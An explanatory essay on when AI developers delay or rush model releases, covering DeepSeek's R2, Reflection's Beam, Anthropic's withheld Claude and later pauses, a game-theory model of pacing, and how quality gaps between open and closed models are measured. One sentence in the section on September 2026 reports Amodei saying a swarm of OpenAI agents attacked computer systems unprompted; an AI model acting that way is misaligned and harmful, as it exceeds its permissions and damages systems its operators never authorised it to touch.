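A small calculation shows when a wider gap leads to waiting and when it leads to giving up. Suppose that a release earns a developer 10 units of attention, and loses 2 units for every point by which the model is visibly worse than the leader's. The developer closes the gap by one point a month. Meanwhile the public's interest in new chatbots is fading, by d units a month. If the gap starts at G points, a release in month t is worth

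10 − d·t − 2·(G − t)

until the gap has closed, and 10 − d·t after that. Attention can't fall below zero.

For each month it waits, the developer loses d as attention fades and gains 2 as the quality gap narrows. If d is 1, it should wait until the gap has closed. If d is 3, waiting does more harm than good, so it should release now or not at all. A rival then launches a model that widens the gap from 2 points to 6.

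| Attention lost each month | Gap | Value of releasing now | Value of releasing when the gap closes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Release in month 2 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 4 | Release in month 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Release now |
| 3 | 6 | −2 | 0 | Never release |

So the same launch delays one developer by four months and drives the other out. In the last row, attention runs out during the fourth month, well before the developer has caught up. Whether a developer waits depends on whether attention fades faster than the developer can repair its reputation. The launch changes how long the repair takes but neither of those rates, so it doesn't cause a developer that wanted to release immediately to wait.

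The calculation also shows why a niche is attractive. Suppose the developer in the last row finds a smaller market that offers only 6 units of attention, but each point of the gap takes away just half a unit because the customers mainly want something else. Releasing there immediately is worth 6 − 3 = 3, which is better than nothing.

The example leaves out a lot, most seriously the leader's next launch. The patient developer in the second row plans to release in month 6. If the leader widens the gap by another 4 points in month 5, the developer faces a gap of 5 and needs until month 10 to close it, when nobody is paying attention any more. It would have done better to release in month 4, when the release was worth 2. A developer that expects frequent launches therefore shouldn't wait for a perfect moment, so the fear of pre-emption matters here too.

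The example is also generous in assuming that the gap closes steadily. A developer without enough chips might close it by only a third of a point a month. Waiting would then save two thirds of a unit and lose a whole one, so the developer would gain nothing by it, even if attention faded slowly. The example also ignores sales, users' feedback, wages paid while waiting, and the option of releasing a modest model first and a better one later. It counts only the gap that people can see, so a developer whose customers can't tell the two models apart loses nothing by releasing.

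### DeepSeek's missing successor

The Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to follow R1, its hugely successful reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), with R2 in May 2025. R2 was meant to code better and to reason in languages other than English. At the end of June, it still had no release date. *DeepSeek R2 launch stalled as CEO baulks at progress* (techpartner.news, 2025) reports that chief executive Liang Wenfeng was not satisfied with R2's performance, and that engineers had spent months refining it to get his approval for a release. The article relies on a report in The Information, which cited two people with knowledge of the matter.

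DeepSeek seems to have preferred being late to looking bad, but it was also short of chips. American export rules had recently cut off the H20, the Nvidia chip that Chinese companies had been using, and The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* noted that DeepSeek's models were heavily tuned for Nvidia hardware. In August the company denied that R2 would come out that month. KrASIA's *DeepSeek says no R2 model yet* (2025) attributed the delay to both Liang's doubts and the shortage. A day later, KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) cited reports that DeepSeek had tried to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Labelling the training data had also taken longer than planned.

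These explanations are hard to separate, because a company that can't train its model properly is likely to end up with a model its chief executive dislikes. If DeepSeek delayed R2 for fear of comparison, it had a finished model and chose to keep it back. The account of engineers refining R2 while they waited for Liang's approval supports this explanation, but the failed training runs count against it. DeepSeek's public statement covered only the date. The reports also don't connect the delay to any particular rival's launch, so they are weak evidence that launches cause waiting, but decent evidence that a small developer will let a planned date pass when it is unhappy with the model.

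DeepSeek still upgraded R1 in late May 2025, and The Decoder judged that the new version brought DeepSeek back level with the top models from OpenAI and Google. The company also kept improving V3, its general-purpose model. People would have expected a much bigger improvement from a model called R2 than from an update to R1, and would have judged it accordingly. A developer worried about comparisons can therefore hold back the new name and still release the improvements, so counting only the big numbered releases would exaggerate how long it waited.

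In July 2026 DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was pausing its second funding round, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Days earlier, comments about competition between America and China, which many people attributed to Liang, had spread widely online. DeepSeek itself called the pause while investors were waiting, so it doesn't look like a developer that had given up because nobody would pay for its next model.

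### Reflection AI releases anyway

Reflection AI, a New York company that two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, had raised more than $2 billion by January 2026. That month, co-founder Ioannis Antonoglou said the company planned to release what it hoped would be "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" later that year, according to *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026). This public target made comparison with other open-weight models unavoidable.

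Reflection originally aimed to release its model in early 2026 but missed that date. The forecasting company FutureSearch later estimated an even chance that the model would come out by late January 2027, and about a one-in-ten chance that it would come out by mid-October 2026. According to the newsletter Turing Post, Reflection announced the model, Beam, on 5 October and released it for download on 16 October. FutureSearch noted that Beam scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index, ranking 11th of the 12 open-weight models listed there. It was 29 points behind the top open-weight model.

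Reflection released Beam even though the model fell far short of the company's own goal, which counts against the claim that a wide gap makes developers hold their models back. One possible reason is that waiting had become extremely expensive. FutureSearch estimated that Reflection was spending roughly $150 million a month on rented computing power, and a company that spends at that rate may need to show investors and customers something. The project also continued after Beam's release, and a technical report in November confirmed that Reflection was already training a larger model.

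The earlier delay is harder to explain because none of these accounts includes Reflection's own reason for it. Reflection may have feared a bad comparison. It is at least as likely that it lacked computing power, since it signed its biggest deals, with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, only in June and July 2026, after the early target had passed. A lack of money is the least likely of the three explanations, since investors valued the company at $25 billion in April.

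Reflection also chose its comparison carefully. It aimed Beam at GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, argued that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open", which rules out the leading closed models however good they are. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, described the likely customers as Western companies and governments that don't want Chinese models or can't use them. Customers who rule out both closed and Chinese models have few alternatives, so Beam's low rank matters much less to them. Reflection had agreements with several US government agencies by the time of the launch (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*).

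This is specialisation by country and licence. Beam is still a general-purpose model with 501 billion parameters, so the niche doesn't make training cheaper. FutureSearch's central forecast was that Reflection would be earning $35 million a year by the end of 2027, with a range of $1 million to $350 million. Even the top of that range would pay for less than three months of computing at the 2026 rate. FutureSearch also gave Reflection only a 5% chance of having the top open-weight model at any time before 2028. A niche can protect a developer from an unflattering comparison and still be too small to keep it in business. As of late 2026, Reflection was relying on its investors to cover the gap between its revenue and its costs.

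### What money buys, and where small developers still fit

*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) explains why a wide gap stays wide even though the basic methods for training language models are public. It uses a distinction that the economist David Teece introduced in 1986. An inventor may profit because nobody else can copy the invention, or because the inventor owns other things a business needs to sell it, which economists call complementary assets. For example, a drug company whose patent has expired can still dominate through its brand and distribution network.

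Azoulay and colleagues thought that secrecy and patents would not keep newcomers out of AI for long, because engineers change jobs and the most important design, the transformer, had been published in 2017. They expected complementary assets to keep newcomers out instead, and named six that favour large companies. The most obvious is the computing equipment for training. Meta's plan to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024 implied spending about $10 billion at retail prices. Serving a popular model to millions of people takes another large stock of chips, and may soon cost more than training it did. Large companies also have more private data to train on, and can afford lawyers for the copyright disputes. They can pay for extensive safety work, which reassures customers and regulators, and for developing the tests that everyone uses to compare models. Finally, they get more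 feedback from users, though Azoulay and colleagues thought it was too early to say how much this would help.

A big launch adds to some of these assets directly. ChatGPT brought OpenAI a huge number of users and everything they typed. It brought more chips only indirectly, by making investors willing to pay for them. So a follower that waits six months may improve its model and still fall further behind in customers and data, which the example above doesn't account for. The cases of DeepSeek and Reflection both support the emphasis on computing power. DeepSeek had one of the most admired models in the world and still couldn't release R2 on time, and Reflection had to commit billions of dollars to equipment.

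Azoulay and colleagues expected large companies to confine most newcomers to the "application layer", where a startup adapts an existing model to a particular job and sells the result. They compared this with smartphones, where thousands of companies sell apps but very few make an operating system. They were more hopeful about competition in applications than in the underlying models, though they worried that the owners of those models might overcharge developers or take their data. A small company that moves to this layer stops competing on the underlying models, where it was losing. It also benefits when the leader launches a better model, because its own product improves.

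They overstated how completely the giants would shut others out of training large models. By 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai were all releasing competitive ones, and Reflection had at least entered the field. They had allowed for some of this, writing that cheaper training methods and distillation might let laggards leap ahead, and that the most valuable assets might be ones nobody had thought of yet. Still, entry was expensive for all of the newcomers, and the prediction has held up better for companies without billions of dollars or a government that wants them to succeed.

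A launch by a large company helped many small developers decide not to start from scratch. In early 2023 Meta was offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers when somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Within a month, university groups and startups had produced many adapted versions. Azoulay and colleagues found that by the end of 2023, 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups were built on LLaMA or on its direct descendants, Alpaca and Vicuna. The figure shows how quickly developers will build on a good free model, but not how many abandoned a plan to train their own, since few of these groups could have afforded to do so.

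An open launch may push more small developers out of large-scale training than a closed one does. When OpenAI releases a closed model, a startup can still sell its own weaker model to people who want to download and modify one. When Meta gives away a strong model, that business largely disappears. Azoulay and colleagues hoped that a "rogue" technology giant that gave away its models would keep the industry competitive by letting small companies experiment cheaply. They also recognised that free models reduce the profit in making rival ones, and so might divert innovation towards applications. A small developer that builds applications on Meta's model may release its next product sooner, and with a better model inside it, than it otherwise would have.

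## The case that a smaller developer can hold back, and can itself set the pace

In the cases so far, smaller developers reacted to the leaders' launches, but in 2022 a smaller developer acted first. Anthropic, then a young company with far less money than Google and much less fame than OpenAI, had a chatbot better than anything the public could use and chose not to release it. People still disagree about whether that decision slowed the race between AI companies or helped to start it.

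### Anthropic keeps Claude to itself

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but decided to use it for safety research instead of putting it on the market. The company explained that decision a year later in its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), six days before it offered Claude to businesses. By March 2023 Anthropic was willing to release Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed.

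That wording implies that Claude was well ahead of public models in 2022. Anthropic had less money and attention than larger developers, but its model was not worse than theirs. The case therefore applies less to developers whose models are a generation behind, because holding those models back would not slow anyone else down.

Anthropic trained Claude, a model it didn't intend to sell, because it thought safety research needed a capable model. It argued that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, and that some methods of making models safer don't work on small ones. It kept Claude private to try to avoid setting off a race and speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology.

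In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a blunter account on a podcast, NDTV reported. He said the company had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once OpenAI released ChatGPT, the arms race had begun anyway, so Anthropic felt free to release its own model. Amodei thought "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI".

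He was describing, more than three years later, something his own company did to its credit, so his account deserves some skepticism. The basic facts match what Anthropic wrote in 2023, but it is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up by holding back. It may not have had the chips or staff to serve millions of people in 2022, in which case it gave up less than ChatGPT's success suggests.

### How ChatGPT got its date

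A Reuters investigation from June 2026, published in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* and based partly on four people familiar with the matter, complicates Amodei's story. In 2022 some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant", while co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. OpenAI officials at one point considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, they heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One source recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November. The journalist Karen Hao has also reported that rumours about Anthropic set off the rush.

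So OpenAI rushed out its product because of a smaller company that hadn't released anything, and that launch later made other developers hurry. OpenAI said it launched because it wanted users' feedback, which may also be true, but that doesn't explain why it launched when it did.

By Anthropic's account, OpenAI was also racing against a launch that wasn't planned. OpenAI had evidently heard rumours that a chatbot existed, but not that its makers meant to hold it back. In the model of pre-emption, a developer responds to the risk it believes it faces, and a rumour can raise that perceived risk as much as a release can.

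Whether Anthropic slowed things down depends on what one thinks it would otherwise have done.

| What Anthropic could have done | When the public would have got such a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Release Claude soon after training it | Perhaps the summer of 2022 |
| Train Claude and keep it back, as it did | 30 November 2022 |
| Not train Claude at all | Perhaps March 2023 |

Amodei's "few months" are the difference between the first two rows. Critics on AI safety forums point to the difference between the last two, which is about three and a half months in the opposite direction. Both can be right, but the critics' figure is uncertain because March 2023 was only a date OpenAI had considered, and another company might have launched a popular chatbot before then. Amodei's figure is no more certain, since Claude might not have caused the same sensation as ChatGPT.

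Anthropic's defenders reply that OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, and that the boom would not have started that winter if it hadn't. One of them ranked the options from best to worst by how much they speed up the field: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that rivals hear about, demonstrating it, and releasing it with a lot of publicity. By that ranking, Anthropic aimed for the second option and got the third. This is a reasonable defence of its intentions, but it means accepting that an unreleased model can still make a rival hurry.

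### Restraint as a costly signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, writing for CSET in 2023, treated the delay as a costly signal of Anthropic's restraint. A costly signal is a statement or action whose sender will lose money, reputation or political standing if it backs down or breaks its word.

Holding back a finished model is a believable signal because the developer gives something up by waiting. Any company can announce that it cares about safety, so the announcement reveals very little. But suppose a reputation for restraint is worth 5 units to any developer. By holding back a finished model, a developer that mainly wants to do research on it would lose 3 units, and one that mainly wants customers would lose 8. Only the first developer will wait, so anyone who sees a company waiting can tell which kind it is. If each lost only 1 unit by waiting, both would wait and nobody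 could tell them apart.

Imbrie and colleagues list four ways of making a signal costly. A sender can bind itself with a public promise, take on an upfront cost it can't recover, take on costs that fall due later, or take on an upfront cost it hopes to recover over time. Anthropic's delay is closest to taking on later costs, because it would miss out on customers in the following years.

A signal also works only if the rival receives it. Anthropic told the public about the delay only in March 2023, when it was about to end. In November 2022, when news of Anthropic's restraint might have reassured OpenAI, OpenAI had only rumours, and they alarmed it. Imbrie and colleagues warn that signals are noisy and easy to misread. The delay may still have helped Anthropic's reputation later.

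The commercial loss from holding back was also bearable. Anthropic concentrated on business customers, and by the end of July 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with more than $40 billion for OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts everything its customers pay, including the share it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI leaves out what it pays Microsoft. Even so, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and still built a very large business, which wouldn't happen in a race where the loser gets nothing.

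### Had Anthropic promised to stay behind?

Many people took the delay as evidence that Anthropic's general policy was to keep up with the best public models, so that it could do useful safety research, but not to release anything better. At least two people who had talked to Amodei about strategy, one of them an investor, came away with this impression. In a 2023 podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic hadn't caused the recent acceleration and shouldn't try to build much bigger models than other companies.

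In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the model outperformed its competitors. Critics argued that either this was true and Anthropic was pushing the frontier after all, or it was false and the marketing was misleading. They also pointed to a leaked investor pitch, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. It would be strange to raise billions of dollars on that prediction while planning to stay second.

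Defenders answered that nobody could find a public promise. One employee recalled that, before joining, he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about each release, not as never taking the lead. Others noted that Claude 3, released a year after the original GPT-4, was only slightly better than it on most tests and worse than one of OpenAI's later versions.

The defenders are right about the public promise, but an unwritten understanding is a poor signal because a company can benefit from it for years and lose very little by abandoning it. If Anthropic's recruits and donors heard that it wouldn't lead, while its investors heard that it would, at least one group was relying on something false.

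A second argument concerned whether Claude 3 would make OpenAI less careful. If OpenAI brought its next model forward by three months, it would have to cut that time from initial training, later fine-tuning, safety testing or product development. It could hardly skimp on training if it wanted to beat Claude 3, so the most likely cuts would be to safety testing and product development. The person who made this argument still doubted that Claude 3 would make OpenAI hurry, because Claude 3 was so close to GPT-4. A model as good as the one OpenAI planned to release next would have been a greater worry. This suggests that a smaller developer puts pressure on a leader mainly when it catches up or goes ahead.

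### DeepSeek and the pressure on OpenAI

OpenAI admitted to such pressure in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Altman wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that "we will pull up some releases". Within days OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and let people use it without paying. But it had announced in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so R1 can't explain that date.

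R1 probably had more effect on OpenAI's attitude to open models. Altman said at the end of January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history", and in August it released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Releasing them was a bigger change than moving a launch by a few weeks, but R1 may not have been the only cause, since many other companies were also releasing open-weight models by then.

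OpenAI and Anthropic have similarly redirected each other's work. According to Daily Sabah, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more resources into its competing tool, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, said that whenever one releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow.

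### When two rivals can slow down together

If a rumour is enough to make a rival hurry, it is unclear whether companies can hold back at all. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit will slow down without a government making them. Fudenberg also worked on the 1983 model in which a firm that is slightly behind gives up. The new model adds a disaster that would ruin both firms.

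Each firm chooses how fast to improve its technology, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below that maximum. While the better firm's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves, and α is larger than β.

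Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with safety research. If both "pace", meaning that they improve only as fast as safety research does, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but disaster strikes at some rate, λ. In the simplest version λ is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. When firms discount future profits at rate r, the value of each future, as a multiple of current profit, is

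pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is therefore worth more to both firms when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

That isn't enough to make them slow down. If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down sacrifices growth, and the rival's progress still reduces its profits. Racing remains the best reply until λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is a higher threshold. The example below sets α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3. An outcome is stable if neither firm can gain by changing course on its own.

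| Risk of disaster when racing (λ) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a similar case, in which the risk grows as technology gets further ahead of safety. A firm with a small lead gets 0.345 if it races from the start, but 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up while the rival keeps racing. The firms can solve this problem if each promises to pace for as long as the other always has, and to race forever after any breach. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

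Restraint also depends on firms seeing what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a technology and releasing it, and assume that rivals learn about it only on release. A firm can then break the agreement and build up a lead before its rival reacts. With the numbers in the middle row, a firm that secretly races gets 0.38 if its rival finds out after 0.3 units of time, which is less than the 0.40 from pacing, but it gets 0.41 if the rival takes a full unit to find out. The agreement breaks down once the delay is longer than about 0.6. The units are arbitrary, so this can't be converted into months. The delay makes no difference in the other two rows, where the risk is either too low for pacing to last or high enough to deter cheating on its own.

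This helps to explain why Anthropic's restraint in 2022 didn't spread. Anthropic kept quiet about its strong model, and a rival that hears rumours of such a model can't tell whether its owner is being careful or preparing a launch. The danger also looked small. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to act coherently in the world and researchers couldn't have learned much from them about future dangers. If so, the situation in 2022 was closer to the first row, where nothing holds a profit-seeking rival back. His argument also weakens Amodei's claim that the few months gained in 2022 were valuable.

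In the model's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, and only the leader ever waits. So the theory gives little reason to expect small developers in general to hold back. Anthropic could hold back in 2022 because, unusually for a small company, it had the better AI model.

The model's main weakness here is that it has only two firms. A deal between OpenAI and Anthropic would matter less if Google or a Chinese developer could overtake them both. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts both firms equally, but one company's embarrassing chatbot may help its competitors.

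### Anthropic in the lead

Anthropic made its strongest promise of restraint in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, the same month that Amodei recalled the 2022 delay.

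Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy instead commits Anthropic to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

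Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the policy change a strategic announcement "to show that they're open for business".

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives Anthropic's argument some support. A promise to stop regardless of what others do gives rivals no reason to slow down, whereas a promise that depends on their behaviour might. But a promise to match rivals' safety efforts also lets Anthropic become less careful if they do. Dropping a public commitment after two and a half years also makes Anthropic's next one harder to believe.

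A developer can set the pace in safety as well as in capability. Amodei's broader defence is that Anthropic starts a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. GovAI adds that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

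Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks the strategy works best from the front, but still works to some extent from behind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that if Anthropic can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, it has less excuse for encouraging them to race by coming first. Anthropic has sometimes denied that second place is enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, which includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

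Anthropic held back again while it was in the lead. It had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, Anthropic shared them with just a few partners, for defensive security work. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei wrote that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Unlike in 2022, rivals had some idea of what Anthropic had and why it was waiting, because outside partners were using the models.

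In September, Anthropic faced both pressures at once. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. On the 12th, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, saying that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. A week later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum.

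Anthropic had commercial reasons to worry. Astra already accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expenses company, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Customers of OpenRouter, which directs developers' requests to different models, had just spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Some investors were reconsidering Anthropic's position shortly before the company was due to go public.

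Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning. Releasing another model wouldn't have strictly contradicted that call. Amodei had asked for coordinated limits on how fast capabilities improve, and one of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic was checking the model's safety before deciding. Still, the Reuters report suggests that a leading company whose chief executive wants everyone to slow down reacts to a rival's launch much as a smaller company would. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, but Reuters hadn't named the model under discussion, so it isn't clear whether this was the one considered in response to Astra.

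Later that month Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice to hold back. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to a particular incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that it also added a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve future ones.

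Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is supported by an estimate from the research organisation METR. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made in three months the year before.

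It is less clear that the delay hurt Anthropic much. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was going to spend the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. OpenAI had also delayed a model that autumn, which left it less able to take advantage. Anthropic announced the pause eleven days after its shares began trading, so it had already raised its $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss.

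Since 2022, Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. This could make its restraint easier to believe, because the evaluators could tell whether the company had really postponed work it would otherwise have done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals would find restraint worthwhile only if they learned this quickly and Anthropic knew as much about them.

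## How wide the quality gap is, and how well users can see it

After a big launch, a developer nearly level with the leaders has reason to hurry its own release, while one far behind has reason to delay or leave the market. Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the public state of the art, and much of that range comes from the choice of tests.

Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing smaller developers with leaders. Large developers such as Amazon and OpenAI have also released open-weight models. But most of the smaller developers near the top publish their weights, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to them.

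### Yardsticks and their faults

The simplest way to measure the quality gap is a fixed benchmark, a set of questions that every model answers. In 2023 the leading Chinese models were nearly 20 percentage points behind the top American model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. By the end of 2024 the difference was 0.3 points, according to Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), an account of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Chinese developers had improved greatly, but the test can't show how large the remaining gap is when every good model scores near the top.

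A formula from educational testing makes the problem clear. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the chance that the model solves the task to be

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

In spring 2026 CAISI (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) on every task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 14 times as high, but the resulting gap in success rates is very different on easy and hard tasks.

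| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 99.8% | 3 points |
| Middling | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Very hard | 1% | 12% | 11 points |

The difference in ability is the same in all three rows, but anyone who tried the models only on the easy tasks would conclude that DeepSeek had caught up.

Blind preference votes don't use fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model rated d points above another should win a share of their contests equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The AI Index found that the top model's rating was about 12% higher than the tenth model's in early 2024 and 5% higher in early 2025. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero on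 the rating scale is arbitrary. But if the tenth model had 1,300 points, visitors comparing the two would have preferred the top model about 71% of the time in early 2024 and 59% in early 2025.

Votes measure what visitors like, and visitors mostly can't check whether a long answer is correct. They also tend to make short requests, so the ratings are little evidence of how well a model works alone for hours.

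A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. The two best known come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets GPT-5 at 150. Combining tests smooths out the quirks of each one, but a good average can hide one dramatically worse result. The newsletter Interconnects, whose author works on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, argues against averaging for this reason. An index also needs new tests as models outgrow the old ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that an index made of today's hardest tests gives all 2023 models very low scores and ranks them almost at random.

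The last yardstick expresses the gap as the time since a leading model first reached the follower's score. Months are easy to understand, but they can mislead. A lag grows every day that the follower releases nothing, even if the leaders release nothing either. The amount of progress in a month also varies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December 2026, using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 and Amazon's Ergo with 323. Kimi was about three months behind the leader and Ergo about three months behind Kimi, yet the first gap was 31 points and the second only 14.

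The measured lag also depends on how uncertainty is treated. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag would have been six months.

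### How the gap has moved since GPT-4

Epoch's scores allow a rough history. The table pairs a leading closed model with a leading open-weight one at five dates.

| Date | Closed model | Open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 (126) | Llama 2 70B (113) | 13 |
| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | Llama 3.1 405B (129) | 1 |
| End of December 2024 | o1 (143) | DeepSeek-V3 (133) | 10 |
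| Late January 2025 | o1 (143) | DeepSeek-R1 (140) | 3 |
| Late April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (159) | Kimi K2.6 (152) | 8 |

Each score could be wrong by several points, so the gaps of 1 and 3 points may not be real, but the 13-point gap in 2023 is much larger. GPT-4 was also ahead of closed models from smaller companies. Anthropic, still a small developer then, released Claude 2 four months after GPT-4, and it scored 120. The French startup Mistral released its Large model in February 2024, almost a year after GPT-4, and it scored 121. When GPT-4 launched in spring 2023, small developers faced a model that would take them a long time to match.

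Since then the gap has opened and closed repeatedly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reopened it in December 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 nearly closed it about a month later. The AI Index reported that the gap between the best closed and open models fell from 8% in early 2024 to 1.7% in early 2025. The second figure comes from just after R1, when open-weight models were unusually close, so it was a poor guide to the gap over the following year.

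Extending a straight line through such figures can produce a dramatic forecast. A chart that circulated online showed the lag on one index shrinking steadily. Dborin's *Prediction* gave 3 December 2026 as the date when an open model would reach the frontier if the trend continued. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind.

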